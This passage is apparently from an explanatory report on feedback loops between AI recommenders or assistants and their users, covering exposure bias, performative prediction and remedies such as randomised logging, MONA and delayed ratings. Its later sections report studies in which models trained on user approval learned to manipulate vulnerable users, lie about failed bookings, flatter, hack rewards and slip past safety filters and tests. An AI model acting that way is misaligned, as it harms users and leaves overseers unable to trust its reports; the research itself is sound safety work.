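Counting taps exaggerates the card's effect too. The worker accepted the news card 14 times, but would have opened the news site about 10 times anyway, so the card added only about 4 visits. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives a similar example of a shopper who looks at winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat, but might have searched for a hat anyway. Estimates that recommenders generate 10% to 30% of a site's activity come from counting such clicks, so they probably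 overstate the effect.

### Exposure bias

Exposure bias is the distortion that arises when a log records responses only to what a system showed. Suppose the assistant has never offered to draft the summary table for the report. The log contains no evidence that the worker dislikes the idea, but a model that treats missing taps as a lack of interest will score the offer low, and the assistant will continue not to make it.

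The same bias affects offline tests. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) points out that testing on a log favours models similar to the recommender that was running when people made their choices. For example, the MovieLens site recommends films by finding patterns in many users' ratings, so models that work the same way will probably do well on its public data. If an assistant has shown news cards for a year, a test on that year's log will favour a replacement that also predicts the user will read the news.

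### What simulations of recommenders found

Chaney and colleagues simulated communities of 100 users, with ten new items arriving in each round. They compared four common kinds of recommender with one that ranked items at random and an ideal one that was given how much each user would benefit from each item. In one version, the recommenders trained once, after 50 rounds, and then ran for another 50. In the other, they trained after ten rounds and again in each of the remaining 90.

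Chaney and colleagues measured how alike two users had become by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. With a single round of training, similar users at first became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, but the difference later disappeared. With repeated training, every recommender except the random one made users more alike than the ideal one did, without a matching gain in benefit. Users whose choices had converged most with their nearest neighbour's also tended to benefit less.

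The simulated users' tastes never changed. The effect came from the rule for choosing items, which multiplied each item's appeal by its rank to the power of −0.8 and picked the item with the highest result. An item in second place therefore had to be 1.74 times as appealing as the first to beat it, and an item in tenth place 6.3 times. Each user also chose one item per round and never chose the same item twice. Never repeating a choice is reasonable for films, but the worker opens mail every morning. A single card that the worker can ignore may also have less influence than a ranked list from which every user must choose.

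In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) studied the case in which tastes do change. Their simulated user saw five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. Each item had an interest score, and a score of 0 meant a 50% chance of a click. For many items, each click raised the score by up to 0.01 and each refusal lowered it by the same amount. At 0.01 per click or refusal, 100 more clicks than refusals would raise the score from 0 to 1 and the chance of a click from 50% to 73%. For other items, clicks lowered the score and refusals raised it, as if the user grew tired of the items they clicked.

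Four of the five recommenders soon narrowed to the same few items. Greater accuracy made the problem worse, since a recommender that knew the user's current interests exactly pushed those interests to extremes faster than two that had to infer them from clicks. Even random recommendations changed the user's interests, though much more slowly.

Jiang and colleagues found two remedies for the drift, showing random items and continually adding new ones, but neither always worked. A little randomness in the most accurate recommender sped up the drift because it uncovered items in which the user's interest could grow faster. Only larger amounts slowed it down. Adding new items stopped the drift for recommenders that explored, but not for the one that was given the user's interests.

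These results depend heavily on the assumption that interest can grow without limit. Jiang and colleagues prove that if interest tends to return to a resting level, it will stay bounded, whatever the system recommends. Similarly, if the card has the same effect on the worker every morning, the loop settles at 70% after one round of retraining. It will rise further only if reading the news makes the worker want more of it.

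Newer simulations start from real logs. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) used Amazon purchases and concluded that the feedback loop made each person's purchases more varied but concentrated total demand on a few popular products. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) added music listening and reached a less favourable conclusion. It simulated two years of use with eight recommenders, retrained every month, and varied the share of choices that came from recommendations between 0% and 100%. At every share, each person's choices became less varied over time.

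The later paper attributes the narrowing to the feedback loop, but the same narrowing occurred at a share of 0%, when simulated users ignored the recommender, which suggests another cause. Of the items these users considered, 80% were already popular with everyone or had often been chosen by the same user before. That rule alone could narrow their choices. Comparing users who follow the recommender with users who don't, at the same point in time, is a better way to isolate its effect. After two years, music listeners who relied more on recommendations had more varied habits than those who relied on them less. The difference was small for Amazon shoppers.

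The evidence that demand becomes concentrated is stronger, at least for the Amazon data. One recommender raised concentration from 0.71 when nobody followed it to 0.95 when everyone did, on a scale where 0 means all products sell equally and values near 1 mean a few products account for nearly all sales. The effect was much smaller for music and varied between recommenders.

### Evidence from real viewers

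Experiments have generally found that recommendations affect people's opinions less than their choices. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people on a site that resembled YouTube.

In three of the experiments, people watched up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage, choosing each next video from four recommendations. Some people got three recommendations that took the same side as the last video, and others got two. The more one-sided recommendations raised the share of liberal videos among liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowered it among conservatives' choices by 12. But if people had picked at random, the larger supply of same-side videos alone would have produced a shift of about 12 points.

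Political attitudes hardly changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, most effects were indistinguishable from zero, and the few clear ones were about 0.03 to 0.05. A typical session lasted 23 minutes, so the experiments can't rule out effects that build up over months. The recommendations also did not adapt to the participants through retraining, so the experiments tested whether a display changes behaviour and opinions, but not what happens when a model learns from those changes.

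Studies of the real YouTube disagree. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes one study that found a filter bubble, especially for right-leaning users, and another that found the recommender favoured mainstream and politically neutral channels. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), automated accounts first watched the videos that real people had watched. Liu and colleagues report that when accounts with an extremist history switched to moderate videos, YouTube's recommendations soon stopped reflecting that history. Users may find it easy to reverse a feedback loop that adapts this quickly.

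None of this rules out the loop in the worker's log, which requires a change in behaviour but not in opinion. The worker can mislead the model by opening the news site more often, even without liking the news any better.

### A stable model and a good one

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a mathematical theory of forecasts that affect what they predict. The theory covers any model whose use changes its data, from traffic forecasts to credit scores. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A forecast can also make the predicted outcome less likely, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes. A worker who sees "you will probably read the news now" might open a work report instead, out of embarrassment.

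Let D(θ) be the data that people produce when the company uses model θ. The theory distinguishes two properties:

- A model is **performatively stable** if no other model has a lower average loss on D(θ). Retraining on its own log leaves it unchanged.
- A model is **performatively optimal** if its average loss on D(θ) is lower than any other model's loss on the data that the other model would produce.

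Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. The same numbers can describe a worker who writes the report on 60% of mornings without meetings and 40% of other mornings. Suppose the assistant displays its forecast, and every 10 percentage points above 50% make the worker 2 points more likely to write the report, while forecasts below 50% have the opposite effect. On mornings without meetings, a first forecast of 60% raises the true rate to 62%. Retraining raises the forecast to 62%, which raises the rate to 62.4%, and with further retraining both settle at 62.5%.

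That forecast is stable but not optimal. Under the squared loss that Perdomo and colleagues use, the best forecast for mornings without meetings is 66.7%, even though the worker then writes the report only 63.3% of the time. The forecast is too high, but it makes the worker more predictable, which reduces the expected loss by more than the overestimate increases it.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining leads to a stable model if the loss has a suitable bowl shape and small changes to the model cause sufficiently small changes in behaviour. Otherwise, retraining may never settle. With somewhat different conditions, stable and optimal models are also close together. The news and report cards break the requirement of small changes, because the display switches completely when the forecast crosses 50%. Both cards then lead to stable models:

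| Card shown | Forecast after retraining | Average loss on its own log | Report mornings out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50% news, 50% report | 0.693 | 10 |
| report | 55% report | 0.688 | 11 |
| news | 70% news | 0.611 | 6 |

The loss here is the cross-entropy that recommenders train on. Of the three options, the news card gives the lowest loss because it makes the worker most predictable. It also leads to the fewest mornings on the report, which is what the worker wants to work on. The performatively optimal model would therefore give this worker a worse outcome. This loss measures only prediction error, so developers can't use the theory to identify the better card unless they include the worker's interests in the loss.

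Stability is an even weaker guarantee. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable predictor as one that cannot be refuted by the data it produces. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods for finding stable models arrive at the model with the highest possible loss on its own data. If an assistant's accuracy stops changing between retrainings, developers can conclude that the feedback loop has settled, but not that the resulting model is useful.

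### Text suggestions that change what people write

AI writing tools also show the part of the loop in which what a system displays changes what its users do. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. Others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early large language model, which the researchers had instructed to argue that social media is either good or bad. Writers could accept a suggestion one word at a time, ask for a new one or ignore it.

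Another 500 people judged the opinions in the finished posts. The suggestions considerably affected both the posts and the writers' answers to a later survey about social media. This change in opinion contrasts with Liu and colleagues' results, perhaps because people who accept a suggested argument present it as their own. The topics also differed, and Jakesch and colleagues chose one on which they expected people to be fairly open-minded.

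The experiment shows what a strongly slanted assistant can do. Jakesch and colleagues repeated the hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence to keep the suggestions from simply following the writer's view. Ordinary autocomplete has no such instruction. Participants also took the survey soon after writing, so it doesn't show how long the change lasted.

Jakesch and colleagues also describe earlier research by Arnold and colleagues, who found that biased suggestions could affect reviews of films or restaurants. Arnold's work also linked text suggestions to shorter, more predictable writing. This matters for the loop because predictable writing makes a text predictor more accurate, just as the news card made the worker's mornings easier to forecast.

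Suggestions can influence people's writing even when nobody has deliberately slanted them. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 people from India and 58 from the United States and randomly assigned them to write alone or with autocomplete from GPT-4o. Each person wrote four short texts in English, including one about a favourite food and one about a festival.

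The suggestions made both Indian and American participants more productive, but helped the Americans more. They also made the Indian participants write more like Americans, in both style and content, and some described their own food and festivals as an outsider might. Each of the four groups had only 24 to 36 people, who wrote for a single session, so the result is weaker evidence about habits than about what people write while suggestions are on the screen.

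The model didn't change during either experiment, so neither contained a complete feedback loop. A company could complete the loop by training the model on the finished texts. A saved document usually doesn't show which words came from a suggestion, so the model's own phrasing would count as evidence of how people in India write. A test on those texts would show that the new model predicts them better than the old one did.

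### Loops that run through many users

Two papers examine what could happen if this process ran across a whole population. Both combine real data with simulation:

| Part of the study | Real | Simulated or synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues, group discussion | starting opinions from Reddit, a discussion site | the people, their adviser and all later opinions |
| Qiu and colleagues, chat logs | users' messages and the dates of model changes | nothing, but the link to training is an inference |
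| Törnberg and colleagues, model training | survey answers and the training of open models | the users and their feedback |
| Törnberg and colleagues, market for AI models | estimates of how people choose a model | 5,000 users and four changing models |

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) begins with a mathematical model of N − 1 people and one AI adviser, all trying to estimate the same number. The people tell the adviser what they believe, the adviser combines their beliefs, and each person then treats its answer as independent evidence. But the answer already includes each person's own opinion, so they count that opinion twice. In the next round, the adviser passes their extra confidence on to everyone else.

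Let λ₁ be how much weight the adviser gives to each person's belief and λ₂ how much weight each person gives to the adviser's. A full round trip multiplies the recycled confidence by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

With 100 people and both weights at 0.05, the result is 0.25, so the recycled confidence fades and everyone eventually finds the right number. With both weights at 0.2, the result is 4, so the recycled confidence grows faster than new evidence can correct it, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. Real people may trust an adviser less when it draws on a larger crowd, so having many users does not guarantee this outcome. The model also leaves out evidence the adviser gets from elsewhere.

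Qiu and colleagues then had 100 copies of a small language model play people who repeatedly consulted an adviser. Opinions on all four topics converged near one end of the scale. This shows the mechanism can work in ordinary language, but the researchers told the copies how much to trust the adviser, and language models may be easier to persuade than people.

The observational part used about 838,000 conversations between ChatGPT models and 167,000 users of a public chat site. If training on human data reinforces popular ideas, the variety of ideas in users' messages should start falling faster when a new model version arrives. On the main measure, which covered moral, political and religious ideas, this happened at all three version changes the researchers could test. Variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users.

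Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active users individually. All six measures pointed towards less variety after a version change, but only two were statistically significant. The researchers say they are not certain why the drops occurred. A new version might attract different tasks or answer in a different style, and either could change users' messages even if training on earlier users had no effect. The results are consistent with a feedback loop, but the timing of the drops alone can't establish one.

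*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible feedback loop. If Democrats and Republicans prefer different assistants, and each company trains on its own users' feedback, the assistants might start giving different political answers and attract even more one-sided audiences.

An earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans provides some evidence for the first step. Political identity predicted which of four AI systems people chose, even when they earned money for accurate answers. With that payment, the gap between Democrats and Republicans was about 20 percentage points.

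For the second step, Törnberg and colleagues trained pairs of identical open models on synthetic feedback. In each pair, one model got feedback from a 90% Democratic audience and the other from a 90% Republican one. On 160 new questions that divide the parties, the two models chose different answers in 12% to 41% of cases, depending on the model family. Some of that difference may be random, but in all 15 pairs the answers differed, on average, in the direction of the feedback. Gentler training reduced the figure to 3–4% in the two families tested. The result therefore depends on how strongly a company trains on feedback, and real audiences are probably less one-sided than these.

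The complete loop existed only in the simulated market, where small initial differences between models grew as their audiences separated. Randomly reassigning the feedback to different models almost eliminated the effect. Nobody has tested whether real users would notice the differences between the trained models and switch because of them.

One remedy is to pool feedback from both audiences, which cut the disagreement between two models from 32% to 4% in a small training test. But somebody has to decide whose preferences count towards the shared standard, and averaging may hide a minority's needs. Pooling also wouldn't help the worker, because a shared model can still learn from everybody's response to the same news card.

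### Recording and randomising what the system shows

The first precaution is to record exposure. Each log entry should include what the assistant showed, what else it could have shown, the model version and the policy's probability of making that choice. Chaney and colleagues recommend at least logging which recommender was running. The extra records cost little to store, but they can contain private information, such as an unopened suggestion about a medical appointment.

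The system has to record what it shows and also randomize some of it. If the worker sees the news card every morning, even a perfect log contains no information about what the worker would do on a morning without it.

Suppose the assistant shows the news card often on mornings without meetings and less often on busy ones. It shows no card on a random 10% of quiet mornings and 50% of busy ones. Left alone, the worker opens the news site on 30% of quiet mornings and 70% of busy ones, so the overall rate is 50%. In 100 mornings of each kind, the log will contain:

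| | Mornings without a card | News site opened |
|---|---|---|
| quiet | 10 | 3 |
| busy | 50 | 35 |

Simply averaging the mornings without a card gives the wrong answer, because most of them were busy. Inverse propensity weighting corrects this by dividing each count by the probability that the policy would show no card:

unweighted: (3 + 35) / 60 = 63%

weighted: (3 / 0.1 + 35 / 0.5) / 200 = 50%

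Weighting makes the estimate noisier, because each quiet morning without a card counts as ten mornings. If the worker had opened the news site on five of them instead of three, the weighted estimate would have been 60%. If the policy always showed a card on quiet mornings, the probability of a quiet morning without one would be zero, and no weighting could recover the missing information. Chaney and colleagues tried weighting in their simulation and found that it could make users both better off and less alike, though they call the result preliminary.

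Off-policy correction uses the same idea to train a new policy on an old policy's log. It weights each example by the probability that the new policy would make the recorded choice, divided by the probability that the old policy would make it. If the old policy showed the report card 20% of the time and the new one would show it 60% of the time, each example in which the card was shown counts three times. Google's engineers have used a version of this method to train a YouTube recommender on logs from earlier recommenders. Developers often cap the largest weights so that a few examples don't dominate, but this brings back some of the bias.

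Random exploration occasionally shows something other than the policy's first choice. This provides the variation that weighting requires, but users sometimes get a worse suggestion. A holdout, in which the assistant shows nothing, can also leave users worse off. If the assistant withheld the report card on 20 mornings, the worker would work on the report on about one fewer morning.

For a single worker, the bigger problem is how long it takes to collect enough data. If the assistant shows no card on a tenth of working days, collecting 100 unassisted mornings will take about four years, and the estimate could still easily be off by 10 percentage points. A company with 10,000 similar users can collect 1,000 unassisted mornings in a day, but the resulting estimate describes only the average user.

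Developers can withhold the card at random moments or from some people entirely. If the worker's news visits stay at 50% on randomly chosen mornings without a card, the card affects behaviour only while it is on the screen. If they rise to 60% over several months, and nothing similar happens among people who never see cards, the card has probably changed the worker's habits, as in Jiang and colleagues' simulation. Comparing the worker's mornings with and without a card would miss part of this change, because the habit would carry over to the mornings without one. Comparing people who see cards with people who never do avoids this problem, but the second group goes without a feature that might help them.

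### Why weighting is harder for free text

Inverse propensity weighting works best when the system chooses from a short list and makes each choice fairly often. An assistant that writes its own suggestions may never produce the same sentence twice. For example, "Shall I draft the summary table?" and "Want a first version of that table?" are different outputs, so researchers can't use the log to see how the worker responds to the same suggestion on different mornings.

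The probabilities are also hard to use because a language model calculates the probability of a sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its pieces. If a new model makes each piece of a 40-piece suggestion 5% more likely than the old model did, the suggestion gets a weight of 1.05⁴⁰, or about 7. If the new model makes each piece 5% less likely, the weight is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 0.13. Small differences between the models can thus make one record count more than 50 times as much as another.

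To get around this, the assistant could randomly pick a type of suggestion, such as "open the news", "draft part of the report" or "nothing", and record the probability of that choice before the model writes the text. Weighting would then work for the types much as it does for the worker's cards. It would not correct for the wording, though, and Jakesch and colleagues' experiment suggests that the opinions in a suggestion can matter as much as its topic.

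Cursor trains Tab on users' new responses to the current version. This mostly avoids the mismatch between the model that collected the data and the model being trained, so Cursor has little need to reweight old responses. But every response still comes from someone who has been using Tab. To learn what programmers would have written without it, Cursor would need to withhold suggestions at randomly chosen moments, rather than when the model expects a rejection.

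## When training rewards influence over the user

The feedback loop around the news card arose without any reward for changing the worker's behaviour. Some training methods do reward the model for such a change. This depends on whether the model's output reaches the user before developers calculate the reward, and on how much of the user's later behaviour the reward covers.

### Credit for changing the user

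A model trained on a log of twenty past mornings can improve only by forecasting better, because its predictions can't change what the worker did on those mornings. The same is true of LongNAP, although it uses reinforcement learning, because the people in its log used their phones in 2021 and never saw its predictions. An agent like SleepWalk could also improve by making its user more predictable if it acted on its predictions and then trained on what the user did next.

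Now suppose that a live assistant earns a point for each tap. An ordinary news card gets a tap on 50% of mornings. A card with an alarming headline gets a tap only 30% of the time at first, but seeing it once makes the worker anxious about the news, and taps rise to 70% from the next morning on. The expected rewards are

ordinary card: 0.5n

alarming card: 0.3 + 0.7(n − 1)

where n is the number of mornings that the reward covers. Over one morning the ordinary card wins, over two they tie, and over twenty the alarming card wins by 13.6 to 10. A model that optimises the longer total will learn to make the worker anxious, even if nobody who built it had that in mind.

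| Training method | Credit for changing the user |
|---|---|
| prediction on a fixed log | none |
| repeated retraining on new logs | none from each update, though the log may still drift |
| choosing between versions tested on live users | yes, if the change appears during the test |
| reinforcement learning on one reaction at a time | for swaying that reaction |
| reinforcement learning on a total over many interactions | also for making later reactions easier to win |

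### Hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines how changing the training method can alter what a model learns when the measure of success stays the same. In the paper's terms, an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the model's score. It is hidden if the training method would not lead the model to that behaviour, and revealed if it would.

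In their first test, a model predicts two random targets that both average zero. If its predictions didn't affect the targets, it would do best by predicting zero for both. But when it predicts more than 0.5 for one target, the other stops varying on the next step. This false prediction adds about 0.25 to the squared error but removes the other target's variance, so it lowers the total error whenever that variance is above 0.25.

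The second test is a game that a model plays against its own previous move. Defecting adds half a point to the current round's reward and subtracts a full point from the next round's. Always cooperating averages 0 points per round and always defecting averages −0.5, but a model trained only on the current round's reward should defect.

Models trained in the ordinary way passed both tests, almost never sacrificing current performance to make the future easier. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a model and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the models often failed. A copy that happened to make its own future easier scored well, so the selection step made more copies of it.

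A short reward horizon sometimes failed as a safeguard, even without selection. One short-sighted learner cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. Because it usually repeated its last move, most of its experience was either cooperating after cooperating, which earned a reward of 0, or defecting after defecting, which earned −0.5. It therefore credited the current move with a benefit that came from the previous one.

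Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender in which showing an article raised a user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked their recommendations came back less. Selection between versions made predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. The extra change appeared only in models above 60% accuracy, so weaker models may look safe in a test like this.

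Companies that choose between candidate models in live tests apply a mild form of this selection. In an ordinary A/B test, each user keeps the same version throughout, so a version that makes its users easier to please benefits from that change. Krueger and colleagues moved the models between copies of the environment at every step, which is like giving each user a randomly chosen version at every visit. This largely fixed the problem in the two simple tests but did not work well in the news simulation.

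### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use the term "user tampering" for cases where a recommender changes a user's opinions to get clicks later. To define it, they imagine a world in which recommendations have no effect on preferences. If the same training would have produced different recommendations in that world, the system is exploiting user tampering.

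The simulated recommender made 30 recommendations in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking any other. Seeing an article from the opposing side made the user more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a maximum chance of 75%.

Showing this user only left-wing articles would bring about 12 clicks. If eight right-wing articles were enough to reach the limit, showing those first would bring 0.8 + 22 × 0.75 = 17.3 clicks. The trained recommender found a similar strategy. It used roughly the first quarter of the sequence to infer the user's leaning. It then showed left-wing users mostly right-wing articles for the second quarter, and left-wing articles, which they now favoured more strongly, for the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users,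 but didn't use the strategy on centrists because nothing it showed them strengthened their preference for either side.

A much cruder policy, which recommended at random for ten steps and then stuck with the most successful source, earned a similar total reward. The trained policy therefore polarised users for little extra reward. It seems that developers could prevent this without losing much reward, at least in the simulation, but they also can't count on a large jump in clicks to alert them to it.

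### Measuring and penalising the shift

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose estimating a recommender's effect on users before releasing it. They train a model on past recommendations and choices to infer how preferences change, then use it to simulate those users interacting with the new recommender.

Some change in preferences is normal, so the developers also need something to compare it with. Carroll and colleagues use the preferences users started with and those they would have developed with random recommendations, which roughly stand in for having no recommender. A system does well if users would also have liked what they chose under these other preferences.

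| Simulated system | Engagement | Value by starting preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system had the highest engagement because it shifted users toward preferences that were easier to serve. The items they ended up choosing had about zero value by their original preferences. Adding the two reference values to the reward removed most of this effect. It also reduced engagement to 30% below the long-horizon system's level, but only about 8% below the short-sighted system's.

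All three projects are limited because the researchers wrote the rules for how users change. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that opposing articles polarise people, and Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would gain from changing users. The simulations are good evidence that training will produce systems that exploit changeable users, but they provide almost no evidence about how changeable real people are, or whether a real recommender could find the items that would change them among millions.

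### A test on language models

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models learn similar behaviour. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and other language models rated its replies up or down on the users' behalf. Training then made well-rated replies more likely. The conversations lasted only one or two turns.

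| Setting | What tended to earn approval | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| therapy-style talk | support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | encouraged the wish |
| booking a trip | no mention that the booking tool had failed | claimed success, or cast doubt on the trip |
| advice on a risky action | the user going ahead and enjoying it | left out the risks |
| political questions | agreement | agreed even with extreme views |

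The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. Larger models from Google's Gemma family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned it.

At first every simulated user rewarded bad replies, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore reduced the share of such users in the therapy setting to 2%. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to give everyone else appropriate advice.

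A small minority of users is enough to make harmful replies worthwhile if the model can identify them. Suppose a harmful reply earns +1 from the 2% and −1 from everyone else. Giving it to everybody would earn an average of −0.96, so a model that can't tell users apart will avoid it. But if the model can give the reply only to the 2%, it earns the +1 without the penalty. In the experiment, the cues came from a short description of the user's character, and an assistant with months of memory would have many more.

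Williams and colleagues tried two safety measures. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harm in therapy-style talk. They did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, so a developer relying on those scores would have thought the problem was under control.

The second measure used another language model to remove conversations with harmful replies before training. This often helped. In the booking setting, however, the filter caught lies more easily than discouragement, so the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of them, for example by questioning whether the weather was right for the trip.

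The trained models often showed nothing unusual on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the models scored no differently from the original model. Their written reasoning wasn't a reliable warning either, because it nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user.

No real person took part, and Williams and colleagues call the simulated feedback in the risky-action setting unrealistic. They also tried rewards covering up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm, which they attribute to unstable training. So this experiment supports the claim that rewarding approval can produce manipulation, but not that longer horizons make it worse.

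### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did something similar with real users, though Meta was not looking for manipulation. People using the Meta AI chatbot can put a heart on a reply, and about one reply in a thousand gets one. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the hearts and added it to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety.

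| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts, live test | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so the model learned to say goodbye, sometimes in reply to a greeting. When hearts had the highest weight in the reward, it said "bye" turn after turn to people who had typed nonsense. This is reward hacking, but saying goodbye would probably reduce the time users spend, so a reward based on approval doesn't always favour engagement. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Undue influence would be especially worrying in those settings, but the experiment did not test for it.

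Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used automated classifiers to look for harmful influence in 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They searched for chats that could leave people with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that did not reflect their own values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

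In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Williams and colleagues built this pattern into their simulated users, and here it appears in real ones. It's only a correlation, because nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which companies use to turn human judgements into a training reward. Choosing the replies it scored highest did little to change how often risky behaviour occurred. Training on its scores would therefore probably be safer than training directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, though it wouldn't remove the problem.

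Other work has measured what current models do when given a reason to influence people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments with people in the United States, Britain and India, and measures how often models use manipulative tactics separately from whether those tactics work. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models hidden sales goals. When told to promote a $150 travel voucher over a $420 refund, one model used the customer's shortage of money as a reason to take the voucher. Twelve of the 15 models exploited customers' distress or money trouble, while GPT-6.1-sol almost never promoted the goal. The goals came from written instructions, so the result shows that most of these models can target vulnerable people, but not that training on feedback taught them to.

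### Whether users correct the model

Jackson and colleagues expect live users to expose reward hacking, so that each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report" for Cursor. This is convincing when the user can see the failure and soon has a reason to react. Cursor's coding agent usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and a programmer will notice if an instruction produces no edit. Even so, Cursor's staff had to be monitoring the right metric to catch the agent's needless questions.

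It isn't enough for users to notice a problem if the reward can't record their complaints. Meta's reward counted only hearts, so a user annoyed by a chatbot that kept saying goodbye counted as zero, the same as an indifferent user. The version with the most obvious reward hacking also got the most hearts.

Delay is a bigger problem. If medical or financial advice takes 30 days to go wrong, a company that updates its model every five hours could release 144 versions before the first complaint, and all the feedback until then would be favourable.

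People don't complain about some harms because they don't recognise them, as with the users who liked GPT-4o's flattery. Sharma and colleagues found that people who sent a message Claude had written, and then regretted it, rated those conversations well below average, while people who had apparently adopted false beliefs rated theirs above average. Most of the second group kept those beliefs. The low ratings are weaker evidence than they seem, because the classifier often identified those cases by the user's expressions of regret. The high ratings are hard to reconcile with the idea that users will correct the model. They fit the results of an experiment by Sabour and colleagues, which Jiang and colleagues cite. Advisers with a hidden objective made people's odds of choosing the worse option five to eight times higher, and people still rated the advisers as helpful.

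Users who quit a product because they dislike it stop contributing training data. If 60 of 100 users are happy and 30 of the unhappy ones quit, approval among those who remain rises from 60% to 86%, even though the product hasn't improved. The toy news recommender had this effect built in. A company would see the loss in its user numbers, but training on ratings would not penalize the model for it.

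### Shorter horizons and penalties

The simplest remedy is to reward each suggestion only for what happens immediately afterwards. In the example of the alarming headline, a reward that covers only one morning removes any incentive to make the worker anxious, but it still favors the ordinary news card, which gets more taps than the report card. Most of the harm that Williams and colleagues found also arose in conversations of one or two turns, where the model only had to get a good rating on the next turn.

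Short horizons also miss some benefits. Platforms found that some quality improvements took months to show results, which a reward measured only over the current day can't count. Extending the horizon lets the reward measure more of the benefit to the user, but it also increases the model's incentive to change the user.

*MONA* (2025) offers a way around this trade-off. The model optimises only its immediate reward, but that reward includes an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. An overseer who knows the report is due could score the report card highly without waiting to see what the worker does all month. The model gains nothing from a slow strategy that the overseer doesn't recognise as useful. It could still learn to mislead the overseer in a single step, which the paper describes as easier to fix.

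Penalties for shifting users' preferences are harder to transfer from recommenders to assistants. A shop can show random products to estimate how tastes would develop without its recommender, but random sentences from an assistant would be meaningless. A holdout group of users who receive no suggestions would be a better comparison. The penalty would also count against good influence, since someone who takes up running on an assistant's advice has changed as much as someone who takes up gambling.

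### Later ratings and goals set in advance

Another option is to ask people to rate the assistant after they have seen the outcome. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with shopping assistants whose simulated customers couldn't see the products' details. When customers rated the conversation straight away, training raised their satisfaction while the real value of their purchases fell below zero. One model claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer wanted, though neither did.

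Liang and colleagues then showed the simulated customers a likely outcome before asking for the rating, such as the television arriving without 8K. Satisfaction and real value rose together. The outcome doesn't have to be real. It comes from a separate prediction that the assistant's sales talk cannot change, so exaggerating no longer raises the rating. A study with human participants also favoured this method.

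Asking users to rate an assistant's help later lets them judge it once they know the results, but it can't correct for changes in their standards. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to keep her resolution. Alice ends up eating badly and is sincerely content. She would give the assistant an excellent rating a year later, although this outcome would have horrified her when she made the request.

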